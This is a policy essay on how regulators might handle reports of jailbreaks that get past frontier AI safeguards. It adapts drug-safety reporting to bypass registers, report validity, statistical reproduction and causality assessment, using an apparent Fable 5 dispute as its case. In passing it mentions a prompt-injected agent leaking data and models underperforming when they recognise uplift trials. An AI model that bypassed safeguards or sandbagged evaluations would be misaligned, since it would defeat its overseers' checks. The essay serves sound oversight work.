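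A confidential register would work better. The developer would give the regulator a list of the bypasses it has observed, with the general technique, the models affected, the domains tested and the most dangerous result for each. The developer would write the entries, since it knows the most, but the regulator could reject any that were too vague. An entry would count only if the regulator had received it before the developer received the new report. A developer hoping to avoid urgent reports would therefore have to disclose its known bypasses to the regulator first.

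Two more rules from drug reporting would help prevent developers from using the register to hide problems. A marked rise in the use of a listed bypass should require a new report, as a rise in a listed reaction does. Under the 1995 guideline, companies should also report a qualifying reaction across the other forms of the drug. Likewise, if a bypass works on several of a developer's models, the report should name all of them.

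### A trigger for bypasses that have harmed no one

No existing rule supplies the following trigger, although the US requirement to report worrying animal studies and California's provision on deceptive models both show that a reporting duty can apply before harm occurs. A developer would have to report a bypass if it met three conditions:

1. The output gives concrete help with a step towards death, serious injury or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and an assessor can describe how.
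2. There is evidence that the reported technique produced the output.
3. The register does not already list the bypass at that breadth and severity.

The normal deadline would be 15 days. It would fall to seven days if the bypass still worked on a publicly available model and either the technique had become public or someone outside the original test had used it. The period would start once the developer had a valid report, which needs only a few basic details. If harm followed, the existing incident rules and their deadlines would also apply.

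The first condition deliberately omits severity. Developers and regulators tend to dispute how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, and a developer that graded its own reports could keep them from the regulator by grading them low. Without a severity test, the regulator would receive some reports that turn out to be minor. The developer could attach its evidence that other models give the same help, so the regulator would have it in writing before deciding whether to act.

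In Europe the natural recipient is the AI Office, which already receives incident reports about these models. The choice is less obvious in the United States. California's Office of Emergency Services has a legal role but probably has few people who can test a model. CAISI has such people, but developers may be wary of it because it belongs to the department that shut down Fable 5. On balance CAISI is the better choice, because a recipient that cannot check a report has to take the developer's or the reporter's word for it.

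People who report a bypass should also be able to write to the regulator directly. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a system that relied on developers' own monitoring would miss many incidents. The EU code already requires developers to tell outsiders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance is worth copying because it would ease the fear of lawsuits that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, though it would not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

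### Would regulators be flooded?

The main objection to this trigger is that it could produce too many reports. Every model has bypasses, many people look for them, and a cautious developer might report everything. The FDA has had this problem with drug companies. It explained in its 2010 rule that companies may have been over-reporting serious events with little reason to believe that the drug was responsible. These uninterpretable reports, which the agency called "noise", complicated or delayed its detection of real dangers.

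In 2003 the FDA had proposed a definition that would have made the problem worse. A company would have had to suspect a drug whenever a causal link "cannot be ruled out". Nearly all the comments on the definition opposed it, though three supported it as a cautious approach. Critics pointed out that nobody can completely rule out a link, so companies would report almost every serious, unexpected event. Investigating the false alarms would take staff away from other safety work, and the doctors and ethics committees who received the reports might become less vigilant. The FDA agreed with the critics and required evidence suggesting that the drug caused the event.

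The same mistake is possible with AI, but in judging seriousness rather than suspicion. Patients in drug trials are often already ill, so it can be very hard to tell whether the drug caused a particular event. A tester can run a bypass again, with and without the technique, and often get a useful answer within hours. Suspicion should therefore filter bypass reports better than it filters drug reports. Seriousness is the weaker filter, because almost any help with programming or chemistry could plausibly contribute to a death somewhere, and people might come to read "could plausibly lead to" as loosely as "cannot be ruled out". The first condition therefore requires concrete help with an identifiable step. A model that explains in general terms how computer viruses spread would not meet it, while one that writes a working attack on a hospital's network would.

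Better definitions will probably not be enough to stop over-reporting. In December 2025, 15 years after the rule that was supposed to fix the problem, the FDA issued new guidance for trial sponsors. RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary from a professional body for quality assurance, lists reducing over-reporting among the guidance's aims. *Walking the tightrope of justifiable decision‑making*, a study of safety reporting in clinical trials, warns that overly cautious reporting can use up so many resources that academic trials finish late or not at all. Small AI developers could face a similar burden.

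Regulators should therefore tell developers what to leave out as well as what to send. For bypasses that don't meet the conditions, developers could submit a quarterly summary with counts for each domain, which would also begin to fill the gap in near-miss data that Sidhu and colleagues identified. Developers should group minor variations of one technique into a single report, much as the EU code lets them combine similar incidents. In each new report, they should also refer to earlier similar ones and explain what has changed, as US drug sponsors must do.

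Nobody can predict the number of reports with much confidence, so it would be sensible to start with two domains: cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU code already lists both as systemic risks. The FDA can require a sponsor to report in a different format or at a different frequency, and an AI regulator should have the same power. If urgent reports of trivial bypasses began to accumulate, the regulator could move that category to the quarterly summary without a new law.

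## Checking the report and reproducing the bypass

The 15-day and seven-day deadlines proposed above start only when the developer has a valid report. Drug regulators require little for a report to count as valid, which makes it hard for a company to delay reporting by asking for more paperwork.

### What a valid report contains

A drug safety report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. A person is "identifiable" if there is enough information to show that they exist. Under FDA guidance, a patient's age, sex or initials is enough, and a reporter may stay anonymous if the company knows the person is real. A claim that twenty unnamed patients had a reaction does not qualify, because nobody can connect the reaction to a specific patient.

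A bypass found in testing has no patient. Drug safety has a similar case in medication errors that someone catches before they reach a patient. Some countries require reports of these near misses, and the reports need only the other three elements. But the patient also ties a report to one event that assessors can investigate. For a bypass, the record of the exchange can do this, which gives the following proposed minimum:

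| Drug report | Bypass report | Enough | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Someone who observed the bypass and can answer questions | A researcher who uses a pseudonym but replies to messages | A username with no way to reach its owner |
| Suspect product | The exact model version and safeguard settings | Version, date and time, access route, mode and account permissions | The name of the model alone |
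| Patient | The record of the exchange | A complete log of inputs, outputs and any tools the model used | A cropped screenshot |
| Adverse event | The behaviour obtained | The output, and why the safeguard should have blocked it | "It answered hacking questions" |

The second row causes the most trouble in practice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website or another company's product, but most of the forms ask only for the model's name. Users often cannot see which version they are using, so the date and time may be the only way to work it out.

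Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows that this can affect test results. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. A reporter who does not check which model replied could mistake an ordinary Opus 4.8 answer for a bypass of Fable 5. Whether an answer is a bypass also depends on the account, because Anthropic approves some customers for security work, at several tiers, and an approved account may properly receive an answer that an ordinary one would not.

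The reporter can log only what appears on the screen. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep other information, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give it to investigators on request. An agent's written reasoning can be especially useful, and outsiders rarely see it.

The developer should preserve the relevant logs on the day a report arrives and keep them until any dispute is over. The June dispute took 18 days to settle, and Anthropic's 30-day retention period could easily run out during a slower one. A reporter should send a full record unless it contains child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence. In that case, the reporter should describe what happened to the appropriate authority without attaching the output.

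### What to do with verbal evidence

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. A phone call can name the model and describe the behaviour, but without a record of the exchange with the model, the developer cannot repeat the test or be sure that the caller is describing the same finding as a report it already has. The officials' report was also second-hand, because they had not found the bypass themselves. In drug safety, a second-hand report is considered incomplete, and the drug company should try to verify it with someone who has first-hand knowledge. By this standard, the government's call was not a valid report.

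Amazon's paper probably gave Anthropic enough information to see that the report was valid. Amazon's researchers had run the tests themselves, and Luta Security's published account of the paper covers the models, the code examined, the requests and the results. A drug company's deadline starts when anyone working for it, including a contractor, has enough information to see that a report is valid. Under the same rule, Anthropic's deadline would have started when it received Amazon's paper, regardless of what the government said later.

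An incomplete report still deserves follow-up. FDA guidance tells companies to ask specific questions, document each attempt to get answers, and start with cases that are both serious and unexpected. A developer that receives a verbal warning should write down the caller's words, find out who observed the bypass and contact that person. It should also search its recent logs for the behaviour described. It may take precautions straight away, but it does not yet have a basis for grading the severity.

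A government may have good reasons to withhold a record, such as protecting an intelligence source. It could still show the record to a few cleared employees of the developer or to an independent tester, who could then reproduce the bypass without making the technique public.

### Where reporters can send a bypass

A reporter with all four elements may still struggle to find anyone who will accept them. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among the leading developers, offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products, which let users complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it.

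| Channel | Who can use it | Confidentiality | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Invited testers and accepted applicants | Non-disclosure agreement covers everything | Full reward only for a universal bypass |
| Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | Anthropic grades reports against unpublished criteria |
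| Anthropic's cyber channel | Anyone | No non-disclosure agreement; reporter agrees the timing of publication with Anthropic | Unpaid, and covers only Fable 5 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Reporter chooses who receives the report | Still a demonstration in July 2026 |

Bounty programmes pay for a narrow range of findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its biology safety questions. OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000, but after July 27 it accepted only bypasses of GPT-5.6. The company decides whether to give smaller awards for partial success. Someone who gets an answer to a single dangerous question may therefore earn nothing, even though the developer ought to know about it.

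The non-disclosure terms are a more serious problem. Some secrecy is reasonable until the developer has fixed the bypass, but Anthropic's terms continue after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither company's agreement clearly allows a reporter to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. The agreements could also stop a reporter from writing to a regulator as proposed above. They should allow disclosure to governments and affected developers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave also recommend.

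*FMF Information Sharing*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a March 2025 agreement under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Developers may do so privately, but someone who reports a bypass can't rely on it.

Anthropic's cyber channel, launched after the Fable 5 dispute, has much better terms. Reporters need no invitation, may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure. The contrast with Anthropic's other programmes supports their explanation. As recently as May 2026, Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its general security bounty and directed reporters to an email address.

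FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form that Longpre and colleagues built to send one report to several recipients. It has six required fields, compared with up to 20 in the systems they surveyed. One recipient is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's specialists review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. This may be the best route for a bypass that works on several companies' models. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, described FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

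For now, a reporter who has bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards should use Anthropic's open channel. For other bypasses, it is sensible to write to both the developer and CERT/CC, which has its own form. The reporter should keep a dated copy of everything and read any non-disclosure agreement before signing it. Legal protection is still patchy because many of developers' promises not to sue security researchers don't clearly cover jailbreaks. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on disclosure programmes that, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), includes wording for such promises. AI developers could extend that wording to bypasses.

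### Running the test again

To reproduce a bypass, a tester needs the same model version, safeguards, access route and account permissions as in the report. This is difficult if the developer has already changed the safeguards, which it should do if the bypass is dangerous. The developer should therefore keep a private copy of the old configuration. This seems feasible, since Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5.

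The tester should start a new conversation for each attempt, decide in advance what counts as success, and record every failure. Neither the developer nor the reporter should run the test. A developer that wants a low severity grade could stop after a few failed attempts, and the reporter has the opposite incentive. The tester will need an authorised account, or the developer's monitoring may stop the test midway. The tester's report should state that monitoring was off, because a real attacker would have to get past it.

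The number of attempts matters because models answer differently from one attempt to the next. If a technique works 5% of the time, a developer that tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). The developer could then truthfully report that it could not reproduce the bypass, but that would be weak evidence that the technique doesn't work.

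A simple calculation shows what a run of failures can establish. If a technique works with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true success rate were higher than that, *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

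| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to a fix. A developer needs about 300 attempts with no successes to support a claim that it blocks a technique at least 99% of the time. If one attempt succeeds, it needs about 473 attempts in total, and if two succeed, about 630. Anthropic did not say how many attempts were behind its figure of over 99% against the Amazon technique. It acknowledged that a few attempts might still get some information out of the model, so 300 would probably not have been enough.

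These figures are valid only if the attempts are independent. If a classifier always returns the same result for the same text, sending that text 300 times amounts to one attempt. The tester should vary the wording and the target while keeping the technique the same, and report how much each varied.

Even a well-supported 99% block rate can be weak protection. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, unless monitoring catches them first. Attackers also change their approach when something fails, but the calculation covers only the kinds of attempt the tester made. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A block rate measured for one technique is almost no help in predicting how well a safeguard blocks such combinations.

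The test of a fix should therefore have two parts. The first would measure how often the fix blocks the reported technique. In the second, a skilled tester would have a fixed number of hours to get around the fix by any means, and would report how long it took or that time ran out. Results from the second part are harder to compare between testers, but it is closer to what an attacker would do.

If nobody can reproduce the bypass, the assessor should record the number of attempts and the upper bound they place on the bypass's success rate, instead of calling the report false. A complete log that matches the developer's own records is good evidence that the behaviour occurred at least once.

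### Whether the safeguard was meant to stop it

A reproduced bypass may still unlock only requests within the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which Anthropic blocks as a precaution. A larger margin requires a request to look more clearly safe to get through, which stops more dangerous requests but frustrates more legitimate users.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories of use that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish:

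| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
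| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing malware | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

The categories help an assessor sort reports. A bypass that produces ransomware defeats the main purpose of the safeguard, while one that gets the model to scan a public website probably produces only borderline behavior. Reports about fraud or about revealing the model's standing instructions fall outside the cyber policy.

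The Amazon report fits Anthropic's categories less neatly than Anthropic's description suggests. The vulnerabilities seem to belong in the low-risk category, since other models could find them. But one output was code demonstrating an exploit, and Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Moussouris described the output as scripts for testing whether a fix had worked, which would be closer to benign use. Both descriptions could fit the same code. Anthropic may be right that the result was harmless, but given its categories, it should have explained why this code did not count as an exploit.

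Whether vulnerability finding counts as high-risk or low-risk also depends on what other models can do, so an assessor sometimes has to compare models before choosing the category. A request could move from high-risk to low-risk just because a competitor released a better model.

One objection is that the developer sets all these boundaries. It could call almost any embarrassing bypass an intrusion into the safety margin, especially if it publishes its categories after the dispute, as Anthropic did. It can also change the boundaries later. Anthropic has since changed Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer benign requests, and says the cyber categories may change too. Such changes can be reasonable. Moussouris argues that Anthropic's safeguards already stop too much defensive work, so a regulator that forced every developer to widen its margin would not necessarily make people safer.

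A developer should be free to set its own margin, but it should give the regulator a dated copy of its categories before releasing a model. The assessor would then use the version in force when the bypass happened. If the regulator thinks a line between categories is in the wrong place, it can ask for a change that applies to later reports. The categories should not affect whether the developer must report a bypass. An output that gives concrete help with a step towards mass casualties would meet the seriousness condition even if the developer had classed it as low-risk.

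A bypass that reaches only the margin still needs an entry in the developer's register. Reporters often stop once they have proved their point, and Anthropic tells participants in its security bounty to do the same, so the first report may understate what the technique can do. An independent tester should try the technique on a few requests from the high-risk and prohibited categories before anyone concludes that the bypass is minor.

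## Judging what the bypass caused

A tester who reproduces a bypass has shown that the reported technique and the forbidden output can occur together. The assessor still has to judge whether the technique caused the output, and whether the output made any difference to an attacker. Drug assessors face a similar problem with every report, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, cite a review that counted 34 methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. The two most commonly used are a set of categories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) and a questionnaire called the Naranjo scale.

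### The WHO categories

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the WHO on drug safety, developed a system of six categories. An assessor considers the whole case and chooses one. Two tests matter a great deal to the choice. Dechallenge means withdrawing the drug to see whether the reaction stops, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the reaction returns. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, list the criteria:

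| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; disease or other drugs cannot explain the event; plausible response to withdrawal; the event is a specific, recognised medical phenomenon; satisfactory rechallenge, if necessary |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing; disease or other drugs are unlikely causes; reasonable response to withdrawal; no need for rechallenge |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or other drugs could also explain the event; information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear |
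| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable but not impossible; disease or other drugs offer plausible explanations |
| Conditional or unclassified | The assessor needs more data or is still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it or verify it |

UMC deliberately doesn't make its guidance explicit, so a lot depends on the assessor's judgement. Researchers have already adapted the categories to treatments other than drugs. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, a review of clinical trials, judged local reactions mainly by their relationship to the treatment site.

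The categories are for single reports. When several reports describe the same event, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* page recommends the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 list that includes an association's strength and consistency. An AI assessor could use these criteria too if several unconnected testers reported the same bypass.

### The Naranjo scale and a worked case

Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published their scale in 1981. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 a probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one. "Do not know" always scores zero. The instructions in LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health, allow an assessor to rule out other causes only after a systematic and complete search for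 them, and to answer "no" to the question about rechallenge (giving the drug again) only if someone actually tried it.

*Efficacy of Switching From Oral to Intravenous Administration for Dexamethasone-Induced Hiccups* (Mizumatsu, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is easy to score by hand. A 42-year-old man with cancer had been taking a low dose of dexamethasone, a steroid, without trouble. Four days after his doctors raised the dose to 4 mg a day, he developed severe hiccups. Halving the dose helped slightly, and the hiccups were gone four days after he stopped the drug. He later received a higher dose by injection for five days and had no hiccups. The paper does not include a Naranjo score, so the right-hand column is a new assessment.

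| Question | Yes | No | Hiccups case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do previous conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (different route) |
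| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 | 0 (search incomplete) |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| 7. Did the drug reach a toxic concentration in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not measured) |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
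| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 (seen in hospital) |
| **Total** | | | **6: probable** |

Two of these answers are debatable. It seems fairer to call the rechallenge by injection inconclusive than failed, because LiverTox requires a similar dose by the same route for a positive rechallenge. Calling it failed would subtract a point. The man's doctors knew of no link between hiccups and his other medicines, but they did not discuss the tumour pressing on his brain as a possible cause. An assessor who chose the lower-scoring answer to both questions would reach a total of 4 and rate the link only "possible".

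When a score is near a boundary, one answer can change the result. In *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, Alanazi and Alanazi (2026) gave a score of 7 to a case in which a man became depressed after his dose of a diabetes drug went up. They had checked for thyroid disease, vitamin deficiency and several other causes, but still gave question 5 a zero. If they had decided that the checks ruled out other causes, the total would have been 9 and the link would have been rated definite.

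Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, set out to replace the scale after using it on children's cases. So many answers were "unknown" that scores came out too low. Some reactions that every investigator considered definite, such as repeated fevers with low white-cell counts during chemotherapy, did not reach 9. Gallagher and colleagues pointed out that nobody had justified the points given for each answer. Their Liverpool tool is a flowchart in which each answer leads to another question or to a rating of definite, probable, possible or unlikely. It leaves out the placebo question and gives a previous reaction to the same drug as much weight as a positive rechallenge. Mouton and colleagues found that their assessors were unsure how to proceed with the flowchart if the patient had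 died, nobody had withdrawn the drug, or a second drug might be responsible.

The WHO categories are the best starting point for bypasses. Naranjo's points are hard to defend even for drugs, and its question about toxic blood concentrations has no obvious counterpart in AI. The WHO categories' main weakness is vagueness, which more explicit criteria can reduce. Assessors should also write down the reason for each judgement. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes this practice in 215 reports, where a junior assessor recorded the clinical reasoning behind every Naranjo answer and a senior expert reviewed all of it.

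### Three links from technique to harm

A drug acts directly on the patient, so a single judgement of causality is usually enough. A bypass is further removed from any harm. The proposal here is to judge three links separately:

1. The technique defeated the safeguard and so produced the output.
2. The output gave the attacker something that the baseline did not.
3. The output contributed to an actual harm, if there was one.

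For the second link, the assessor decides only whether there was any gain. The size of the gain is part of severity.

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government agreed on the first link, that Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed on the second, because Anthropic believed that other models offered the same help and officials believed that the bypass made it possible to reach Mythos's abilities. Neither side published evidence of any harm, so the third link was not in dispute. Recording the three judgements separately would have made it obvious that they needed a better comparison between models rather than more proof of the bypass.

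In other cases, the parties might agree on the first two links and disagree on the third. Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's files, and the developer's logs show that one of them had used a bypass to obtain malware that no other tool would write. The developer might say the group used different malware, which it had bought. Further testing of the model could not settle this, so investigators would have to compare the code in the logs with the code on the hospital's computers.

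Assessors also need to distinguish an alternative cause from a step in the causal chain. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, give the example of a patient who has a heart attack while taking a drug known to raise blood pressure. High blood pressure is a risk factor for heart attacks, but here it is not an alternative to the drug as a cause, because the drug may have caused it. Similarly, a developer cannot disprove the third link by pointing out that a person chose to run the malware. A stolen password that let the attackers in without the malware would be an alternative cause.

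### Did the technique produce the output?

The simplest test is to send the same request without the technique, which is like giving a placebo. Gallagher and colleagues dropped the placebo question because doctors rarely give placebos outside clinical trials, but this test is easy to run on a model and is probably the most useful one available. In Amazon's test, Fable 5 refused the direct request, which is evidence of this kind.

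The tester should compare success rates over many attempts. Let *p*₁ be the success rate with the technique and *p*₀ the rate for plain requests. If the technique never spoils an attempt that would have worked anyway, the share of successes that it caused is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the technique works in 30 of 40 attempts (75%) and plain requests work in 2 of 40 (5%), the share of successes due to the technique is (75 − 5)/75, or about 93%. If the rates are 50% and 40%, the share is only 20%. The technique then adds little, but the safeguard is failing on plain requests, which should be reported separately and may be the more worrying result.

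An unreliable technique can still be the clear cause of an output. If a technique works 5% of the time and 300 plain requests all fail, the plain success rate is probably below 1%, which would mean the technique caused at least 80% of its successes.

The equivalent of dechallenge is a retest after the developer has patched the safeguard. How much the retest shows about the cause depends on how specific the patch is. The Naranjo scale gives a point for improvement after a specific antagonist (a medicine that reverses the suspected drug's effect), but not after general treatment. A patch that closes only the gap in question is like a specific antagonist, so if the forbidden output stops, the gap was very likely the cause. A patch that blocks nearly all security requests would stop the output whatever the cause. Anthropic's June classifier was in between, because it targeted the reported behaviour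 but also blocked routine coding more often. Its block rate is therefore better evidence that the fix worked than of why the original safeguard failed.

For an AI bypass, rechallenge means repeating the attempt on the old configuration. Hammad and colleagues rank a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence in drug safety. Dechallenge is weaker because some conditions come and go on their own. But doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again. In *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines*, a study of reports from Asia in the WHO's database, the reaction eased after the patient stopped the medicine in 52.1% of reports and returned on reintroduction in only 0.3%. A tester working on a private copy of a model puts no patient at risk, so AI assessors should expect a rechallenge before they call a link certain, even though drug assessors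 can excuse a missing one.

Both tests can mislead if conditions change. In the semaglutide case, the patient restarted the drug after a two-week break. The drug's half-life is about one week, so roughly a quarter of the earlier exposure remained, and Alanazi and Alanazi accepted that this weakened the rechallenge. The same problem could arise when a model has access to saved memories of earlier attempts. In the hiccups case, the drug caused no hiccups when doctors gave it by another route, but the tablets could still have caused them. Similarly, a developer who can't get a technique to work on a different version or through a different product has not refuted the report.

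A developer with a private copy can also switch safeguards off and on one at a time to see which failed. There may be more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that leaks a user's data after reading a malicious web page. The page is one cause, and the developer's poor filtering of incoming text is another.

### Testing the claim that other models can do it

Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that other models could produce the same results. This claim about alternative causes affects only the second link. If it is correct, the safeguard still failed, but attackers gained little or nothing from the failure. The defence depends on a fair comparison between models, which can go wrong in three ways.

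First, the other models may have had hints. The security company AISLE examined vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as evidence of Mythos's abilities. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, all of which detected the flaw Anthropic had featured most prominently, in the operating system FreeBSD. By contrast, in *Needles and haystacks*, by the security company Semgrep, five other models failed to find two of the Mythos vulnerabilities without extremely revealing hints, even though they had the whole file to search.

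These results are compatible, because it is much easier to recognise a flaw in a few lines of code than to find it in a large program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to AISLE's test. AISLE had already largely conceded the point in a passage quoted on Hacker News by the commenter elicash. The company called its results an upper bound on what the models could do alone, but added that well-designed software around a model can narrow the search automatically. If attackers can easily get such software, the baseline should include it.

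False alarms also matter. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted that AISLE's models flagged the flawed code in 18 of 18 tests but also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. If one function in 100 were flawed, the models would at those rates flag it and about 66 of the 99 sound ones, so an attacker would have to check about 67 functions to find one real flaw.

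Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code they already knew was flawed, so it would be fair to give other models the same code. Anthropic did not publish the prompts it used, which makes its comparison hard to check. Semgrep's results suggest that the gap between models may be much larger when they search unfamiliar software.

Second, getting the same result from the comparison model may take more skill. If an expert needs a day to get a result from a free model, but a bypass gives it to a beginner in ten minutes, the beginner has gained a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework in which one threshold is "material uplift" that would enable a non-expert to produce and use a weapon of mass destruction. The framework does not define "material", but it does specify whose abilities matter. A comparison should likewise state the user's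 skill and the time allowed, and keep both the same for every model.

Third, the other models may have given help that their own safeguards should have blocked. Two developers could then each excuse their own failure by citing the other's. Five of the eight models that matched Fable 5's exploit were Anthropic's own, so the company was partly comparing its own products with each other. That doesn't make the comparison wrong. The output was probably harmless if those models safely answer such requests from ordinary users, but if they should have refused, Anthropic had found a problem in five more models.

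Attackers can use a rival model's help whether or not that model should have refused, so withdrawing one model will not remove the help. This is a good argument against an emergency shutdown, but a poor one against repairing the safeguard. The assessor should therefore record two comparisons. The first would include everything an attacker can use today. The second would leave out any model that gave the answer only because of a bypass or a faulty safeguard, and the regulator would notify that model's developer. A model that anyone can download belongs in both comparisons, since nobody can recall the copies.

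The choice of baseline can determine whether assessors find that a bypass helped attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who use little or no AI. Even a modest model may provide a gain over that baseline, while a very dangerous one may provide none over the best rival model. Comparing against the best rival is right for deciding whether one bypass makes matters worse today, but it hides gradual change. If each model is only slightly more helpful to attackers than the last, assessors could find almost no gain ten times in a row while the total grew large. Regulators should track that total separately, without attributing it to the latest bypass.

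*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) requires developers who argue from a comparison to justify the comparator as an appropriate reference. The choice is easy in its worked example, an AI system that helps evaluate bids for public contracts, because officials had already accepted the existing human process. Until there is an agreed comparator for bypasses, which there isn't yet, the developer should list the models and tools it used for comparison and explain why it left others out.

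The most direct test of the second link is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a safe version of the task with the bypassed model and others attempt it without. These studies are slow, so they suit a disputed case better than a seven-day deadline. They can also understate the gain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a model which recognises an uplift trial may underperform.

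### How access limits certainty

The parties to a dispute usually see different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, divide investigators by what they can reach:

| Access | Typical holder | What the investigator can examine | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The developer | Weights, training data, settings and logs | High |
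| Grey-box | A company that uses the model in its own product | Logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use | Medium |
| Black-box | An outside regulator | Inputs, outputs, timing and any reported version number | Low |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an imaginary financial assistant that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The company that deployed the assistant can show that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator can show only that the assistant behaves badly, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their scheme as a first structure for others to test and have not tried it on a body of real investigations.

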